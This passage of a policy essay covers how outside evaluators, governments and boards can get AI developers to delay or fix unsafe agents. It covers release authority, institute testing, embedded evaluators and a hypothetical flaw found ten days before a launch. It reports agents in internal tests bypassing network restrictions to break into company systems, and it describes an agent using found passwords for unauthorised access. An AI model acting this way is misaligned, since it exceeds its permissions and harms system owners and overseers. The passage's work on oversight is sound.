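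However, the counterpart cannot order any of the ten. The head of an AI unit has no authority over hospitals or government contracts, so even the first six will fail if the adviser works only inside the digital ministry. The provider should ask for meetings with the procurement office, the cyber agency and the three sector authorities before sending anyone. The banking supervisor, which already has inspectors and can impose penalties, may be a better main counterpart.

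Some invented figures show how to divide the adviser's time. Suppose the agent's failures would cost the country $100 million a year. Of that, $55 million would fall on ministries, hospitals and banks, and $45 million on companies and households that the first six recommendations do not cover. Halving the damage where those recommendations apply would save $27.5 million and leave $72.5 million.

Retraining the agent would help everybody. If it prevented 80 per cent of the remaining damage, it would save another $58 million, more than twice as much as the six local measures. But if the country has only a 10 per cent chance of persuading the developer to retrain it, the expected saving is $5.8 million. If an ally's support raises that chance to 40 per cent, the expected saving rises to $23.2 million. The local measures are worth more at either probability, so the adviser should begin with them,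 but should also look for an ally.

The EU's AI Office is an obvious place to seek help if the developer also sells in Europe. The country could record each incident using the categories of harm in the EU's code of practice and send the evidence to the office. The office could then demand information or require changes, which the small country cannot do. But Schwab and colleagues cite a concern that the office has too few resources for its job. It may also give priority to problems inside the EU. One well-documented break-in would probably get more attention than a general warning.

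Several countries could also act together as customers. Suppose the developer makes a profit of $5 million a year from this country, and retraining the agent would cost it $50 million a year in extra work and lost performance. One country's threat to stop buying would not persuade the developer to retrain it. At least eleven similar countries would have to set the same condition, putting $55 million of profit at stake, to make retraining worthwhile. Each country would be tempted to keep using the agent while the others took the risk, so they would do best to announce the condition together and apply it from the same date.

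The condition should require proof that the agent no longer searches for passwords, and should not favour any country's suppliers. Otherwise the developer's government might treat it as a trade barrier. The countries would also need to agree on a test, and the foreign institute could help most with this. It could supply the software, train a few people to run it and let them repeat the test whenever the developer released an update.

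Testing before release remains the hardest recommendation to secure, but the country can depend on it less. The procurement office and the hospital regulator could require a trial on systems without real patient records before anyone installs a major new version. They should exempt urgent security fixes. If the developer provides early access, the trial can take place before release and hospitals can have the new version on the first day. Otherwise, hospitals get the new version a few weeks later, and the developer's payment is delayed too.

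## AI safety help for company staff who cannot delay a release

A small country that wants a safer AI agent has to persuade the company that makes it. Outside experts who work with the company have much better access. However, their counterparts are usually safety researchers, who understand the tests and often agree with the findings but cannot postpone a launch. Someone more senior makes that decision and also has to consider customers, investors and rival companies.

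### From the safety team to the chief executive

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone they appoint makes the final decision on releasing a model, after hearing from an internal safety advisory group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that quotes this rule, gave OpenAI 75 per cent for its release decision procedure but 0 per cent for having a risk committee of senior managers, because it found no mention of one.

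An outside finding may therefore have to pass from a safety researcher to the advisory group and then to the chief executive. The board can question the chief executive's decision, but only if somebody tells it about the finding. Other companies may divide the work differently, so an evaluator should ask how before starting.

The safety group probably has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over small matters, such as adding a filter. It has much less over a major launch, which the chief executive has strong reasons to approve.

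Authority is also useless to people who do not yet know that something is wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

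### Working without authority

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The ethics staff's coworkers were mostly friendly and willing to help, but the ethics staff could not require changes before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money. One former ethics worker said sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a product.

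Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. Engineers wanted to know what fairness score they had to reach, perhaps 80 or 85 per cent, but often neither the law nor the company had set one. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

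Some ethics staff still got changes made by joining projects early or by describing a fairness problem as a product fault. Raising an alarm just before a launch was riskier. One man left his company because he expected to have to become a whistle-blower and saw no protection for whistle-blowers.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the interviews cannot show how common these problems were. They also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made at least one recommendation that was never carried out. That figure counts auditors, so it does not show what share of recommendations companies ignored.

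These interviews mainly concerned fairness, and the study is now dated because the industry changes fast. A later one, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), covered staff at eight companies and found that AI ethics teams were still new and small and relied on contractors and volunteers for a significant part of the work. Safety researchers at frontier developers probably have more money and prestige, but some are no happier with the decisions made above them.

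In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress tests of alignment (whether a model's goals match what people intend), stayed, but he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

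Days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both had therefore publicly accepted much of the concern. But the two reasons Amodei (2026) gives for his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* are AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident, and neither is a warning from staff. Resigning can attract public attention, but it ends any influence the person had inside the company.

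### Tests by government institutes

Outside help reaches safety staff in several forms, which differ in who sees the findings and what happens next.

| Form of help | Who receives the findings | Must the company answer? | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the US institute | The developer and US agencies | No | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but no publicly confirmed delay to a launch |
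| Tests by the British institute | The developer and the British government | No | Dozens of weaknesses found, but no publicly confirmed delay to a launch |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public when the evaluator publishes | No announced deadline | Too early to judge |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other, 2025 | Both companies and the public | No | Both reported better results from newer models, but the tests may not be the reason |

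The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart before the model's release. The model completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks for non-experts and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the testing but did not mention any change to the model or its launch.

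CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that allow tests before and after release. Developers often provide a version with weakened safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the model might do if misused (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Experts from other agencies can take part, so officials who protect government networks may learn of a danger even if the developer does nothing about it.

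Developers do not need CAISI's approval. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

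Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff inside a ministry, cannot stop a launch either. Its access to models depends on the US government as well as on the developers.

Companies have good reason to fix a weakness if an extra filter is enough, because the repair is cheap and the launch can go ahead. Some may also have privately delayed a release after a government test. Few would want to announce the delay, so testers probably achieve more than the public record shows.

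In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #173*, Amazon had told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials telephoned Amodei, who thought the problem did not justify shutting the model down. The White House then imposed the controls, and both models were still unavailable a week later.

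Mowshowitz thinks the government made a mistake. He says Fable would find weaknesses in a program when asked to fix it, and that older models could find the same ones. A finding that nobody had tested properly may have taken two models off the market, while no release delay has been publicly confirmed as a result of careful work by government institutes. The difference was that Amazon's warning reached officials who could compel Anthropic to act.

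### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

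For an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Evaluators who work alongside the staff can also notice things they would not have known to ask about. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that these evaluators can check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to.

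Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level of access that would let evaluators publish without approval but show them less than METR sees.

The right to publish took some negotiation. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, as two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

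The companies have good reason to fear leaks, since an evaluator could later work for a rival. But the details of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

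When a company chooses its own evaluators, that is a serious limitation, because it can choose less critical ones next time. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

### What rivals can do for each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests of each other's models. Each had removed some safeguards for the tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models generally respected the order of priority among instructions but were less successful at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

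The models were already public, so the tests could not have delayed their launch. Both companies reported that their next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had improved. But these came out so soon afterwards that the improvements were probably already under way.

Some findings were still practical. Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions when unsure, while OpenAI's answered more often and gave more made-up answers. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, thought his company's models should decline more often and Anthropic's less. Safety researchers can show product managers a comparison like this as a way to improve the product.

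Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to its models, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data to compete. But iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that both teams wanted more joint testing.

Competition law may stop companies from giving each other the help that safety staff most need. Suppose two companies find the same flaw in their unreleased agents. Both safety teams want to delay, but each chief executive fears that the other company will launch first. Sharing the tests that found the flaw might help both companies fix it. If they also promised not to launch until both had fixed it, that would remove the fear, but it would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

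*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists possible legal concerns about collaboration between labs, including that they might restrict output or exchange sensitive commercial information. The possibility of an investigation may deter a company from joining even a lawful safety project. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation the law permits. Felstead suggests new guidance or legislation to protect genuine safety work.

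Such protection would have to be narrow, because companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to agree on prices or keep out a smaller rival. A rule might let them share information about incidents and tests freely but require a regulator's approval for any joint delay. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

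### The White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes problems.

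The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines, each of which leaves an important question open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who decides if the team and a product manager disagree? |
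| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When must the auditor finish, and who sees the findings? |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How well must the controls work? |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who judges whether they are strict enough? |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee | What happens if the company has not complied? |

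All of this is voluntary. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings, so a company could miss the last date without breaking its commitment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common auditor or test method. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

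The board committee could be the most useful part. It should receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, which would give safety staff a route to people who can overrule the chief executive. But a committee that meets a few times a year cannot deal with a flaw that appears the week before a launch, unless someone can call an urgent meeting.

Like the nurses' supervisors in Udaipur, an auditor hired by the company has a reason to be lenient, because calling a problem minor may help the auditor keep the contract. Paying auditors from a common fund, or having the board committee appoint them for a fixed term, would weaken that incentive.

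### Amodei's proposal to let the government say no

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and broader limits on the pace of development.

Under this plan, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It could also block training or use inside the company, subject to a defined administrative process, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). This second power matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did during tests.

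A much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before helping to build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The company said no incident prompted the training delay.

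These steps are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders can slow down when they choose to, but not that a safety researcher or an outside evaluator could make them. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the judgement to the company.

Several safety advocates think the plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues that the proposed waits are too short to keep progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so a regulator might approve dangerous work and make it look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI.

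Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but does not expect Anthropic to support them in practice. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That power would be of little use to an evaluator with good evidence of a slower danger.

Mowshowitz supports letting evaluators into companies, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he complains that the companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, and that tests and audits still need a means of enforcement.

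Other critics think the plan gives the government and Anthropic too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, asks who would restrain the officials able to shut AI down, and expects large companies to write rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. Hot Air's column is harsher, accusing Anthropic of wanting supposedly independent evaluators with close financial and personal ties to the company to control its competitors.

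The accusation about motives is hard to test, but experts who spoke to Reuters shared the concern of Anthropic's opponents about independence. They worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A law could reduce the problem by having a public body assign evaluators and publish any ties they have to the companies. It could also limit the strictest rules to the most powerful models and allow a quick appeal to a court, which the dispute over Fable 5 suggests would be valuable.

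A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could launch if the tests were late. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If each test took 30 days, a single team working on one model at a time could have finished testing only one of them in that period.

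Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, though Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement and became binding later. Voluntary access may therefore be a reasonable start, but for now the evaluators lack those powers.

### A flaw found ten days before launch

In a hypothetical example, an outside evaluator tests a company's new AI agent ten days before it goes on sale. In 12 of 200 trials, the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a system it has no permission to use. The company's safety team repeats the test and agrees that the flaw is serious. A full repair would take 24 days and delay the launch by two weeks. Engineers could instead switch off the agent's access to files, which would take three days.

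The outcome may depend on four things the company could have settled months earlier: a threshold for acceptable behaviour, a named decision-maker, a deadline for a written answer, and the evaluator's right to publish.

| Days to launch | With none of these | With all four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The evaluator emails the safety team | The evaluator informs the safety team, the named executive and the board committee |
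| 8 | The safety team confirms the flaw, and a product manager asks how often is too often | The safety team confirms that the agent has crossed the 2 per cent threshold |
| 7 | The product manager asks for a larger test | The executive answers in writing that the agent will launch without access to files |
| 3 | The release committee asks staff to watch for problems after the launch | Engineers have switched off file access, and the evaluator repeats the test |
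| 0 | The agent goes on sale with the flaw | The agent goes on sale without file access |
| Afterwards | The evaluator's contract forbids publication | The evaluator publishes the finding and the company's answer |

Without the arrangements, nobody has to reject the warning. Each person does something that sounds sensible, and the launch date arrives before anyone decides.

The threshold avoids an argument about whether 12 failures in 200 trials are too many. If the true failure rate were 2 per cent, the evaluator would expect about four failures, and the chance of seeing 12 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. The company can still question whether the trials resemble real use, but it cannot quietly raise the limit just because the launch is close.

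With only a threshold, everyone could agree that the agent had failed while each manager waited for another to postpone the launch. Naming an executive who has the power to delay the launch solves that. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such decisions to have an identifiable owner and a record of who challenged them and how the company responded. The executive also needs a deadline for answering, because they could otherwise spend ten days looking into the problem.

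An example with invented figures shows when the right to publish makes a difference. Suppose a launch with the flaw has a 20 per cent chance of causing $450 million in damage. The company would bear $50 million of that if the warning stayed private, but $200 million if customers and courts knew it had ignored the warning.

| Choice | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone, including the company |
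|---|---|---|
| Launch with the flaw, warning private | 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million | 0.2 × $450 million = $90 million |
| Launch with the flaw, warning public | 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million | 0.2 × $450 million = $90 million |
| Launch on time without file access | $5 million | $5 million |
| Delay for two weeks | $30 million | $30 million |

If engineers can switch off file access, even a company that cares only about its own money should do so, because it would cost $5 million instead of $10 million. The evaluator then needs only to reach the right executive in time. If engineers cannot switch it off, launching with the flaw is $20 million cheaper for the company than a delay, as long as the warning stays private. Once the company expects the warning to become public, a delay is $10 million cheaper than launching. The evaluator could reveal that a serious problem exists, but should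 not publish the method before the company repairs the flaw, because that would help attackers.

The executive could still decide to launch. The evaluator could not prevent this, but the board committee would have a week to intervene. A government with the powers Amodei proposes could block the release, but only if it could judge the evidence within days or order a short delay to do so.

A right to publish may also lead companies to choose friendlier evaluators or give them less access, so the company's yearly report should state how many serious warnings it received and how many changed a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider changed decisions more informative than the number of stopped launches, since a company that heeds warnings early may never need to stop a launch.

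Giving the evaluator access 40 days before the launch would also have helped, because the company could then have made the full repair and repeated the test without dropping the feature or moving the date. An evaluator negotiating a contract should therefore ask for early access to a nearly finished model, even if the company refuses to promise a delay.
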